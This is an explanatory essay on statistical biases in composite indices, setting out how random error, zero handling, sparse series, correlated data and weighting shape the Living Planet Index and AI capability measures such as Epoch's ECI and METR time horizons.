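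The table also ends before November, when Claude Fable 5.2 was released and scored 174. The trend through the earlier record-setters pointed to about 168 for that date, and the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setter was almost exactly 174. Adding the new model would raise the end-to-end rate to about 17 points a year, although its score comes from a later fit and may not be fully comparable. Leaving out the newest record-setter would reveal little here, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached about the same level that month, so a quirk in how one model was tested is an unlikely explanation. But two models released within weeks of each other are not enough to show whether the rate has changed or frontier scores have made a single large jump.

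## How random error turns into a trend

Every count of animals and every benchmark score contains some random error. Averaging thousands of series often cancels these errors, since about half are too high and half too low. But some steps in building an index can turn random errors into a steady fall or rise, even when no single series is extreme.

### Why equal gains and losses don't balance

The LPI averages logarithms, and on a log scale a loss of 20 animals outweighs a gain of 20. Suppose a population of 100 is equally likely to become 80 or 120, so its expected size is still 100. The natural log changes are ln(0.8) = −0.223 and ln(1.2) = +0.182, which average −0.020. An index of many such populations would fall by 2%, even though the total number of animals stayed the same.

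For a population of N that gains or loses Δ animals with equal chance, the general formula is:

mean log change = ½ ln(1 − (Δ/N)²) ≈ −½(Δ/N)²

The bias grows with the square of the proportional swing, so a random swing of two animals biases the index a hundred times more in a population of 20 than in a population of 200. In *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index* (2021), Buschke, Hagan and colleagues derived the same asymmetry and concluded that the LPI could decline even when populations were stable on average.

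The formula describes one step from a known starting point, however, and most animal counts don't start from a known point.

### When the errors cancel after all

If a population always has exactly 100 animals and each survey counts either 80 or 120 with equal chance, the first count is as unreliable as the last. In a quarter of such series, the count rises from 80 to 120 from the first survey to the last, a log change of +0.405. In another quarter it falls from 120 to 80, a log change of −0.405. In the other half, the first and last counts are the same. The average log change is zero however long the series is, because the counts in between cancel when the yearly log changes are added.

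So counting errors alone don't make the LPI fall. A bias appears only if something treats the two ends of a series differently:

| First count | Last count | Mean log change | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or 120 | 80 or 120 | 0 | None |
| Always 100 | 80 or 120 | −0.020 | 2% fall |
| Always 120 | 80 or 120 | −0.203 | 18% fall |
| Always 80 | 80 or 120 | +0.203 | 22% rise |

If biologists began monitoring only where animals seemed plentiful, the first count would always be 120. The next count would tend to be lower simply because the first was high by chance. If they began because a species seemed to be in trouble, the next count would tend to be higher. In this example, a selective start has ten times the effect of the logarithm's asymmetry.

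Researchers sometimes guard against this. *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss*, which compared the trends of common and rare insects, left out species that were absent from a site at the start. Those species could hardly have declined, so their average trend would mostly have been positive.

### Populations that really wander

Animal numbers also fluctuate in reality, and a real change carries over into the following year. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, simulated 500 populations of 50 animals over 50 years, with four kinds of random change:

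| Kind of random change | Average population size | LPI |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around a fixed level, equal in animals | Stable | Stable |
| Scatter around a fixed level, equal in log terms | Stable | Stable |
| Each year builds on the last, equal in animals | Stable | Falls |
| Each year builds on the last, equal in log terms | Changes | Stable |

Scatter around a fixed level is a fair description of counting errors in a stable population, and it leaves the index flat, as the argument about cancelling errors predicts. The one exception is a small drop in the first year, caused by the identical starting size. With a scatter of 10%, the drop would be half a percent and would not recur.

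The LPI falls in the case that Buschke and colleagues simulated. They started 500 populations at the same size and let each gain or lose about two animals a year at random. The LPI fell by as much as 8% over 50 years, while the average population size did not change. Each year's change starts from the size the population reached the year before, so the small log losses add up.

Toszogyova and colleagues argue that this fall isn't spurious, because a few populations grow large while many become rare, and those that reach zero never come back. The typical population has shrunk, which is what a geometric mean is supposed to register. That seems right, but the decline is due only to chance, so a reader who took it as evidence of hunting or habitat loss would be mistaken. Buschke and colleagues suggest comparing the LPI with a slowly declining baseline, much as economists compare investment returns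 with inflation.

The ecologists Talis and Lynch objected in 2023 that most natural fluctuations are multiplicative. A hard winter kills a share of the animals and a good one adds a share, and such changes can cancel out on a log scale. In a 2023 reply, Buschke, Hagan and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations with 16 mixtures of additive and multiplicative fluctuations. Multiplicative fluctuations had almost no effect on the LPI, as Talis and Lynch expected. Additive fluctuations lowered it by an amount that depended on their size, however large the multiplicative ones were.

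The 2021 paper contains a good estimate of how much of the LPI's decline this explains. The researchers started each of the 15,348 publicly available series at its real first value, moved it up or down at random by a fixed percentage every year, and then deleted the years for which the real series had no data. Random changes of 1% a year lowered the index by 0.2% by 2016, changes of 3% lowered it by 1.5%, and changes of 5% lowered it by 4.9%. Earlier research had put typical fluctuations at 2.2% a year on land and 2.8% in fresh water and the sea. At those rates, random fluctuations account for about one percentage point of a 64% decline.

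Small and threatened populations fluctuate more than this, so the effect could be larger in a national index built from rare species. The effect is still far too small to explain the global figure.

### What the 9.6% figure measures

Buschke and colleagues reported that random fluctuations exaggerated the LPI's decline by 9.6%, which is the number people usually quote from their paper. The exaggeration comes from the smooth curves that the LPI's analysts fit to series with six or more counts, not from the logarithm.

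The researchers randomly shuffled the changes between counts in each series 100 times, keeping the first and last counts fixed, and recalculated the index each time. The index ended at 0.46 after shuffling, compared with 0.36 in the original data. The 9.6% is the difference between these two values, in percentage points of the 1970 level. The order of the changes could affect the final value only because the fitted curves did not pass exactly through the end counts.

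The curves are furthest off at their ends when a population fluctuates a lot and its trend bends. Simulated populations fell from 100 animals to 40 in a straight line, quickly and then slowly, or slowly and then quickly. The LPI ended close to the true value of 0.4 when fluctuations were small, but when they were large, its final value for the bent paths was off by more than 10%. Shuffling the changes removes the bend, because changes in random order add up to a roughly straight path.

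The error can also understate the decline. By the same test, the LPI overstated the decline on land by 23 points and in fresh water by 8, but understated it in the sea by 20. These errors partly cancel in the global figure, and a different mix of data could change the sign of the error that remains.

The 9.6 points may not all be error, because the shuffling test treats the first and last counts as the truth. In the simulations those counts were exactly right, so a curve that missed them was wrong. But real first and last counts are as noisy as any others, and the purpose of smoothing is to avoid relying on them too heavily. Buschke and colleagues wrote in a plain-language summary, *Accounting for random population fluctuations in the Living Planet Index*, that their work does "not invalidate the LPI".

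### Series with only a few counts

About a fifth of the series that Toszogyova and colleagues analysed had only two counts. The LPI's decline shrank by 14 percentage points when the researchers excluded these series, and by 26 points when they required at least ten counts. The number of years a series covered made little difference, so the decline is linked to sparse data, not short periods.

*The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, an account for general readers, calls sampling error an "even more serious" problem than the treatment of zeros. In an example from the same team, biologists survey a stable population of three animals in two periods. One series of counts goes from 3 to 5, and the other from 3 to 1. The ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, with a geometric mean of about 0.75, so an index of the two falls by about a quarter although the population hasn't changed.

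But both series in the example start at the true value of 3, and only the second count contains an error. If the first count could also have been 1 or 5, as many series would rise from 1 as fall from 5, and the index would stay level. The team's own simulation of scatter around a fixed level produced this result.

A later test supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues (2026) simulated stable populations ranging from a dozen animals to thousands and added random counting errors. The index stayed close to 1, even when they also deleted data where the real database has gaps. Several members of the LPI's own team took part, but the result is what we would expect from the algebra.

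So sampling error can't fully explain why the sparse series fall faster. Biologists may tend to begin counting in good years, which would affect the sparse series more because the analysts don't smooth them. Or the species with few counts may really be declining faster. Excluding the sparse series makes the index fall less in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

*Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* (Daskalova, Myers-Smith and Godlee, 2020) used a more direct check on series from the Living Planet Database, removing the first five survey points. If a decline were caused by early counts that were high by chance, removing them should weaken it. This check cannot be used on a series with only two counts, because no data would remain.

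### Replacing zeros with small numbers

Zeros cause a better-established problem. Zero has no logarithm, so if a series contains a zero, the LPI's analysts add 1% of the series' average to every value in it. In a series that averages 100 animals, a fall from 100 to none then becomes a fall from 101 to 1, or 99%. Adding 0.1% instead would make it a fall of 99.9%, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either number.

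The LPI's tenfold cap limits a yearly fall to 90%, but this helps only partly. If the counts of 100 and 0 are ten years apart, the analysts spread the fall over ten yearly steps of 37%, and none of them reaches the cap.

A zero at the start of a series causes an equally large rise, and a zero in the middle causes a fall and a rise that cancel. Zeros are more common at the end than at the start, because biologists rarely begin counting animals where there are none, but they do record that a population has disappeared. This biases the index downward, whereas zeros that were equally common at both ends would add only noise. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed all the zeros, the LPI's decline shrank from 67% to 48%. The decline on land shrank from 63% to 29%, while the decline in the sea stayed at 47%.

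Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues then inserted zeros into their stable simulated populations where the real database has them, and the index fell. When they moved the zeros to random positions within each series, the trend became erratic. The number of zeros in the database grew from about 1,000 in 1997 to 3,401 in 2013, so the problem gets worse as monitoring continues.

In the simulation, every zero was false, because the researchers had inserted it into the data for a healthy population. In real data, many zeros record actual disappearances, but even these can mislead if the database misses the species' arrivals elsewhere. Suppose a species vanishes from ten ponds and settles in ten others. If biologists monitor only the ponds where it used to live, they record ten extinctions and no colonizations. *Seasonal Differences in Extinction and Colonization Drive Occupancy Dynamics*, a study of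 a threatened amphibian, describes how sites with historic records of a species can show a decline even when its presence across the region is stable.

### The argument over what to leave out

McRae, Marconi and colleagues, from the LPI's team, replied to Toszogyova and colleagues in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation in the Living Planet Index*, a preprint first posted in 2025. The team agrees that the index is sensitive to zeros, but keeps the zeros because some are local extinctions, which a biodiversity index should include. But the original sources often don't explain what a zero means.

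They also found that their critics had switched off the tenfold cap, had left in overlapping surveys of the same animals, and had split a series in two wherever it had a zero in the middle. To see how much this mattered, they recalculated the index on nearly the same data:

| Treatment of zeros | LPI in 2016, all series | LPI in 2016, only series with at least five counts |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1% of the average (the LPI's method) | 0.38 | – |
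| Treat as missing | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Treat as missing and split the series | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Treat as missing and split, with the cap on | – | 0.73 |

Splitting a series at a zero can hide real changes. If the counts are 100, 100, 0, 40 and 40, treating the zero as missing preserves the fall from 100 to 40, but splitting the series there leaves two flat pieces. Splitting also creates more short series, which a minimum of five counts per series then removes.

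Still, these corrections close only a small part of the gap. With the cap on, duplicates removed and no splitting, the critics' approach gives 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the LPI's own method without duplicates. Most of the difference comes from how each side treats zeros and sparse series, the two choices they disagree about.

The LPI team mainly argues that removing sparse series replaces one bias with another. The critics' filters remove 79% of the land populations in the Neotropics (South and Central America and the Caribbean), but only 18% of those in Europe and northern Asia. They would also discard data such as the two-count records of 42 African savanna raptor species, which span 20 to 40 years. An index without these data mainly describes places that can afford regular surveys, so the 0.71 is not a corrected version of the 0.37.

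In their reply to McRae and colleagues, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova argue that wider coverage isn't worth having if the extra data are biased. They repeat the sampling-error argument with a population of two animals. As before, the first count is correct, and the surveyor then records one or three. They concede that nobody can estimate how much this affected the LPI, and that keeping or dropping sparse series is "probably a matter of taste".

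Their objection to zeros is firmer, and it holds whether or not the zeros are true. A ratio between two years describes how a living population grows or shrinks. Extinction and colonization are different events, and any number substituted for zero, including the cap, is invented. They would report these events separately.

This seems the better way to handle zeros, as long as the separate figure includes arrivals as well as disappearances. On sparse series, the LPI's team has the stronger case, because the critics' explanation works only if the first count is right and the second is wrong. Storch and colleagues also point out that the LPI's choices on sparse series, zeros and weighting all make its decline steeper. That is a good reason to publish the alternatives next to the headline figure, but it doesn't show that any of the LPI's choices is wrong.

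### Records rise even if nothing improves

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't average log ratios, so these problems don't apply to it directly. The most similar problem is in its frontier trend, which includes only record-high scores, so scores that are too high are more likely to be included.

Suppose developers keep releasing models of exactly the same capability, and each model's score has an independent, normally distributed error. The expected record score still rises with the number of releases, and the size of the rise in ECI points depends on the typical size of the error. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.95 to 164.88. That interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 1.8 points. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 have similar standard deviations.

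| Releases so far | Expected record, in standard deviations | In ECI points | Time to gain this at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 2.4 months |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 3.9 months |

A hundred releases with no progress would therefore look like about four months of progress. Four months is probably an overestimate, because some of the error is common to all new models. If the scale is stretched at the top, for example, all their scores move together, which doesn't put any one of them ahead of the rest.

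More importantly, capability has not been constant. When models improve quickly, only a few recent ones are close enough in capability for random error to determine which has the record score. The record is then too high by a roughly steady amount, which raises the trend line without making it steeper.

The published scores allow a rough check. Third place is less exposed to luck than first place, so if luck were driving the record, the record should have risen noticeably faster:

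| | July 31, 2025 | July 31, 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI score | 147.5 | 162.5 | 15.0 |
| Third-highest score | 146.9 | 161.6 | 14.7 |
| Average of the top five | 146.7 | 161.1 | 14.4 |

The gains are nearly the same, so selecting the record score added at most about half a point in that year, and lucky scores did not produce the overall trend.

Individual records are less certain. Three of the twelve steps between record-setting models in Epoch AI's data were smaller than one point. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5, but the uncertainty intervals for GPT-5 Pro and o3-pro are several points wide. The models in each pair are effectively tied, yet each newer model adds a data point to the fitted trend.

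The bias can also change the measured rate of progress if the errors grow. The standard deviation of the error was about 1 point for o3 and Grok 4, released in the spring and summer of 2025, and 1.8 points for the leading models a year later. The top scorer among five equally capable models has an expected error of 1.16 standard deviations, so its expected excess would have grown from 1.2 points to 2.1. That would add 0.9 points, or 6%, to a year's gain of about 14. Later benchmark results have also had the least time to correct the newest scores, which matters to anyone looking for a recent acceleration.

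### Keeping the best of several runs

Epoch AI also selects scores before calculating the ECI, keeping only a model's highest score on each benchmark. It does this to capture the upper end of what the model can do, and higher settings, such as more thinking effort, often do improve performance. But if several settings are equally good, the highest of their scores is partly luck.

If four settings are equally good and run-to-run noise is 3 percentage points, the best of the four results is on average 3.1 points too high. The size of this error in ECI points depends on the benchmark's discrimination. Near a score of 50%, it is 0.6 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. The model's overall ECI would rise this much only if most of its benchmarks had the same problem.

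If every model had four settings, comparisons between them would hardly change. But early chatbots had no thinking-effort setting, while newer models often have several levels. Moving from one setting to four could therefore add up to about 1.5 points to the trend, which is less than six weeks of progress at the current rate. The increase would happen only once unless the number of settings kept growing. Epoch AI limits the effect by combining only results for models with the same name and release date, so scores from a later version of GPT-4o don't count toward an earlier one.

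### Benchmarks on which almost everyone fails

On very hard new benchmarks, luck can also raise a score much more than it can lower it, because a score can't go below zero. Suppose 20 models each have a 1% chance of solving any given problem on a 50-problem benchmark. Most of them will score 0%, but there is an 85% chance that at least one will solve two or more problems and score at least 4%, which is four times its true level.

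In the ECI formula, small differences between benchmark scores near zero correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, a rise from 1% to 4% corresponds to 14 ECI points, or a year of progress. Someone comparing models on that benchmark alone could mistake a single lucky answer for a large gain in capability.

The ECI has some protection against this. If the noise shrinks near the ends of the score range in the way Epoch AI assumes, a score of 1% has only about a twenty-fifth of the influence of a score of 50%. But this also means that, until models begin to solve the hard benchmarks, the best models' scores depend on fewer informative results. Those scores therefore have larger errors, and a lucky model is more likely to set the record.

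Filtering questions to make a benchmark hard can also make a trend start too low. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks in the ECI, excluded questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. Suppose an old model has a random one-in-five chance of getting each question right, and the benchmark keeps only the questions it got wrong. The old model's score on that attempt is then 0%. A new model of the same ability would score about 20%, and so would the old one if someone ran it again. Low scores from the filtering stage therefore shouldn't be used as the first point of a trend.

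## Why related series are weaker evidence than they look

Averaging many series cancels their random errors only if the errors are independent, and in series on animal populations they often aren't. A drought lowers frog numbers in every pond in a district, and closely related species tend to share a diet, a breeding season and a vulnerability to the same diseases. A biologist who counts frogs in twenty nearby ponds has twenty series, but the first few contain much of the information in the rest.

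### How much a related series adds

Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent series that would give an equally precise average. For n equally variable series in which every pair has a correlation of ρ, it is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The uncertainty of an average has two parts. Each series contributes its own error, and each pair adds more if the two tend to err in the same direction. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of series, so with enough series even a weak correlation dominates:

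| Number of series | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 3 |
| 14,700 | 14,700 | 99 | 10 | 3 |

The effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1 the ceiling is 10, and 59 series almost reach it.

When the correlation varies between pairs, ρ is the average over all pairs. Suppose 1,000 populations form 100 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. The average correlation is 0.0045, and the effective sample size is 182. Strong correlations within small groups can therefore reduce the effective sample size less than a weak correlation across all populations.

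The dispute over whether the LPI data could reveal a slow decline depends on whether populations fluctuate independently. Leung and colleagues calculated that their method could detect a fall of 0.2% a year (0.23% before rounding), but they treated every yearly change in every population as independent. Their data cover about 5,000 populations in a typical year. If the fluctuations of those populations had an average correlation of just 0.01, they would provide about as much information as 98 independent populations. The smallest detectable decline would then be √(5,000 / 98) ≈ 7.1 times as large, or about 1.6% a year, which is close to the rate at which the index itself fell.

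### Wildlife trends with the relationships included

Johnson, Beckerman and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing uncertainty in the status of biodiversity change*, measured the effect in ten well-known datasets, including the Living Planet data and the North American Breeding Bird Survey. Together the datasets cover more than 30,000 populations. The researchers fitted three statistical models to each and asked whether the average trend differed clearly from zero:

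| Statistical model | What it assumes about trends | Datasets with a significant trend (95% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Random intercept | Every population has the same trend | 8 of 10 |
| Random slope | Trends differ between populations, sites, regions, species and genera | 4 of 10 |
| Correlated effect | Trends also resemble those of nearby sites and related species | 0 of 10 |

Random intercept and random slope models are the usual choices. Of 44 studies and methods the researchers reviewed, 43% used a version of the first and 50% a version of the second. The random slope model accounts for groups such as regions, but it treats two sites on either side of a regional border as no more alike than two sites on different continents.

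The correlated effect model replaces those sharp borders with degrees of relatedness. It measures relatedness in space by the distance between each pair of sites, and in ancestry by the distance between species on an evolutionary tree. It also allows for correlation over time, because a population that is above its trend line one year tends to be above it the next. In the Living Planet data this correlation was 0.52, which means that in a long series, three yearly counts provide about as much information as one independent count.

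In the model that accounted for relatedness, the uncertainty of the average trend was 3.4 times as large as in the random slope model and 26 times as large as in the random intercept model. The 3.4-fold difference is the better measure of the effect of relatedness, since much of the 26-fold difference comes from the random intercept model's assumption that every population has the same trend. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a 3.4-fold increase is like having about a twelfth of the data.

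A more complicated model can produce wide intervals simply because it is vague, so the researchers also tested its predictions. They removed the last count from half the series in each dataset and had each model predict it. The typical error was 16% for the correlated effect model, 18% for the random slope model and 24% for the random intercept model. In eight of the ten datasets, the correlated effect model was also better than the random slope model at estimating the trend of a population left out of the fitting. It predicts better because nearby populations resemble one another, so each helps to predict the others. For the same reason, each adds less information about the global average.

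None of this shows that wildlife is stable. In the Living Planet data, the random intercept model estimated a decline, the random slope model found no clear change, and the correlated effect model estimated a steep decline with a very wide uncertainty interval. Johnson and colleagues say the true average trend could be an increase, or a much steeper decline than anyone has estimated.

The 3.4 figure also can't be used as a correction factor for the LPI's own error bars, because the comparison did not include the LPI's method of averaging smoothed yearly changes. The researchers also discarded series with zeros or missing years and, in most datasets, the shorter half of the remaining series. This doesn't affect the comparison, because all three models used the same data, but some of the trends the models failed to detect might be detectable with more data.

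The wider intervals matter only when someone uses the monitored populations to estimate how all the others changed, as most people who cite the LPI do. Someone who only wants to know how the monitored populations changed can average them without accounting for the correlations.

### Which correlation matters for an AI index

With 59 benchmarks and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 9. Here ρ must be the correlation between the errors that remain after accounting for general capability. The scores themselves should be correlated, because a more capable model should do better on most benchmarks, and the ECI is meant to measure that shared movement.

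In *Benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains* (January 2026), Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked AI models. The study covered 15 benchmarks, and every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same domain, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different domains.

Putting the correlation of 0.73 into the formula would make 59 benchmarks equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, which is absurd. It would treat agreement between benchmarks as a defect, but Epoch AI reasonably treats that agreement as grounds for combining them into a single index.

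But the figures probably overstate the agreement. Some benchmarks have results for models released years apart, and a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Epoch AI points out this problem and gives the example of METR's time horizons, which include results from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5. The correlations could be much lower among models released within the same few months.

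The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 gives a rough idea of ρ. If scores consisted only of general capability and independent errors, two coding benchmarks would typically correlate no more strongly than a coding benchmark and a math benchmark. If general capability accounts for all of the 0.68, it explains 68% of the variation in each benchmark's scores and leaves 32%. The extra 0.11 within a domain is about a third of that remainder, so ρ is about a third for pairs that share a domain and zero for other pairs. If the 59 benchmarks were split evenly among four domains, about a quarter of all pairs would share a domain, so the average ρ would be about 0.08 and the effective sample size about 10. The estimate rests on medians from small samples, but it suggests that 0.1 is a realistic value for ρ.

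Some of the correlation does not show up in the errors. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble benchmarks in general, all its scores rise together. The fit then gives the model a higher capability estimate, and the remaining errors look small and unrelated. To detect this kind of shared error, researchers need evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as how well the model does real work.

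### Benchmarks that test the same skills

Several of the ECI's benchmarks are closely related. Epoch AI's list includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of OSWorld, and old and new versions of FrontierMath. Epoch AI avoids the most obvious double counting by using only the new FrontierMath score when a model has both. But many other benchmarks test similar skills under different names. For example, SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot, DeepSWE and FrontierCode all involve programming.

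Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how similar benchmarks can skew a score. It re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or software results alone, on the same scale as the general index. A model might have a general ECI of 155 and a math ECI of 160. If its developer had published only math results, the index would put the model at about 160, and more math benchmarks would narrow the interval around 160 without moving the estimate toward 155.

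A whole family of models can also share strengths of this kind. One sign of this is that Claude models do better in coding than predicted, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weak second dimension in the scores that fits the same pattern.

### Models that resemble one another

AI models can be related to one another. Developers release one model in several sizes, fine-tune an old model into a new one, or distill a model by training it to imitate another model's outputs. The ECI data include six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. If all six are unusually good at coding for their general ability, the fit counts this as six pieces of evidence that coding benchmarks are easy, even though all six results reflect one decision about training.

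In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different developers, and those are the models that determine a frontier trend.

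Grouping models by developer wouldn't remove all of the mistakes they share. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. But some shared mistakes may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong option or an error in the answer key would lead many unrelated models to the same answer.

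*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests shared training data and similar fine-tuning as causes. But three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would also have perfectly correlated errors, because they would all make the same error on each question. A high correlation may therefore simply reflect events that were hard to predict.

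*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a test closer to what the ECI needs. Ali gave 24 models 500 questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, adjusted for each model's overall skill, and looked for groups of questions that models still tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern came mostly from one small model's tendency to answer "A". Ali then moved the correct answer through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. A faint pattern remained, but it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of close relatives, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the same number of other models at random never made it disappear.

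Near-duplicate models can create what looks like a separate ability. The result is also mildly reassuring for anyone who summarizes a model with one number, but in simulations the test usually missed a second skill half as strong as the first, and the questions all came from a single benchmark.

### What a published interval covers

Epoch AI's interval for an AI model accounts for noise in the benchmark scores and uncertainty about each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination, but its statistical model has no term for errors that related benchmarks share. If an AI model had 20 equally informative scores whose errors had a correlation of 0.1, the correct standard deviation would be 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independent errors.

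METR does more to account for related measurements. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR (2026) explains in an analysis of its modelling assumptions that it calculates intervals by drawing random families, then random tasks within them, then random attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Some draws leave out a whole family, so the interval widens if a model's result depends on one family that happens to suit it. METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

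The resulting intervals are wide. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models attempt mostly the same tasks, and a task set that overstates one model's time horizon tends to overstate the others' too. If two models' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.75, the gap between the models is half as uncertain as it would be with independent errors. The published intervals don't show this, because METR calculates each one separately.

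Correlated errors therefore affect a trend differently from an average. If every time horizon were 30% too high, the doubling time would still be right, but an error that affects only the newest models would change it. METR thinks that noise in its estimates of how long tasks take people, which the intervals leave out, may inflate the leading models' horizons. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that correcting for this would lower them by about 30%. If horizons appear to double every six months, lowering only the latest by 30% would lengthen the doubling time to 8.1 months in a one-year trend, but only to 6.4 months in a four-year trend.

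The uncertainty of the ECI's trend also has to be calculated separately. Ho and colleagues estimated their 2025 frontier trend at 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For its 2026 trend, Epoch AI refits the whole index 500 times, draws a new line through the record-setting models each time, and uses the middle 90% of the resulting rates as the interval. This captures some shared errors, because misjudging a benchmark's difficulty in a refit shifts many models' scores at once.

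Refitting the trend 500 times can't capture an error that is present in every refit. If the 13 record-setting models in that trend had independent errors of about 1.5 points each, the rate would be uncertain by about 1.3 points a year in either direction. Suppose instead that a shared error grew steadily from zero for the first model to three points for the last, perhaps because developers were getting better at training for benchmark-like tasks. The estimated rate would then be 1.7 points a year too high, and adding more models with the same error would make the wrong rate look more certain. Ten of the 13 models are OpenAI's, so they may well share training methods.

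Even a correct interval for the frontier trend would describe progress only on the kinds of task in the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It cautions that all three lean toward programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training, which limits how far the three can corroborate one another. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived.

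## How weights and grouping decide the result

Every composite index has weights, even an "unweighted" average. Such an average counts each series equally, so the subjects with the most series have the most influence. For example, an AI index built mainly from programming and mathematics benchmarks gives those subjects the most weight, even if nobody intended it.

Suppose a database has 90 bird populations, which stay level, and 10 frog populations, which halve. The index depends on what we decide to count equally:

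| What counts equally | Frogs' share of the weight | Index after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Each population | 10% | 0.93 |
| Each group (birds and frogs) | 50% | 0.71 |
| Each known species, if 60% are frogs | 60% | 0.66 |

To combine groups by geometric mean, we raise each group's own index to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

index = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂ × …

With half the weight on frogs, the index is 1^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 = 0.71. If the birds had halved too, every row would show 0.50, because weights change the result only when the groups have different trends.

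### Weighting animals by the number of known species

The 2020 edition of the LPI included 884 land and freshwater species from the Nearctic (mostly North America) and 800 from the Neotropics, according to figures from Marconi and colleagues. Scientists know of 2,736 such species in the Nearctic and 14,960 in the Neotropics. If every monitored species counted equally, the Nearctic would influence the index slightly more than the Neotropics, which has more than five times as many known species.

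The LPI's producers first tried to fix this by collecting more data. McRae, Deinet and Freeman then introduced the present weights, based on numbers of known species, in their 2017 paper. Marconi and colleagues give the land animals of the Palearctic (Europe, North Africa and northern Asia) as an example:

| Group | Share of the 442 monitored species | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67% | 43% |
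| Mammals | 27% | 25% |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 6% | 32% |

Each reptile or amphibian species therefore has about eight times the influence of each bird species.

McRae, Deinet and Freeman calculated the global index with and without the weights, using the same animal counts. Between 1970 and 2012, the weighted index fell by 58% and the unweighted index fell by 20%. On land, the unweighted index rose by 15%, while the weighted index fell by 38%. The weights steepen the decline because many of the species-rich groups and regions, which get more weight, also have the steepest recorded declines. In the 2020 edition, the average decline was 94% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 24% in Europe and Central Asia.

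Land, fresh water and sea have equal weight regardless of the number of species in each. In the 2017 paper, their indices fell by 38%, 81% and 36%, and the cube root of 0.62 × 0.19 × 0.64 gives a global value of 0.42, a decline of 58%. If fresh water had a fifth of the weight instead of a third, the global decline would be 50%.

Correcting for uneven coverage also makes the index less precise. If the species' trends are equally variable and independent, the effective sample size is:

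effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where each w is one species' share of the total weight. The 442 Palearctic species are worth 442 with equal weights but only about 200 with the LPI's weights, because 27 reptiles and amphibians carry almost a third of the total.

The weights also do not make up for missing data. The 2020 edition included 20 of the 2,480 known reptile and amphibian species of the Afrotropics, which is mostly sub-Saharan Africa. Giving those 20 more weight makes the index more representative only if they are typical of the other 2,460. If biologists chose to monitor them because they were in trouble, the extra weight makes the bias worse.

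In *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, Toszogyova and colleagues also calculated the index without species weights and, after their other corrections, found no clear average decline. But those corrections removed so many sparse tropical series that the share of land populations in the Nearctic or Palearctic rose from 67% to 82%, according to figures in the reply by McRae and colleagues.

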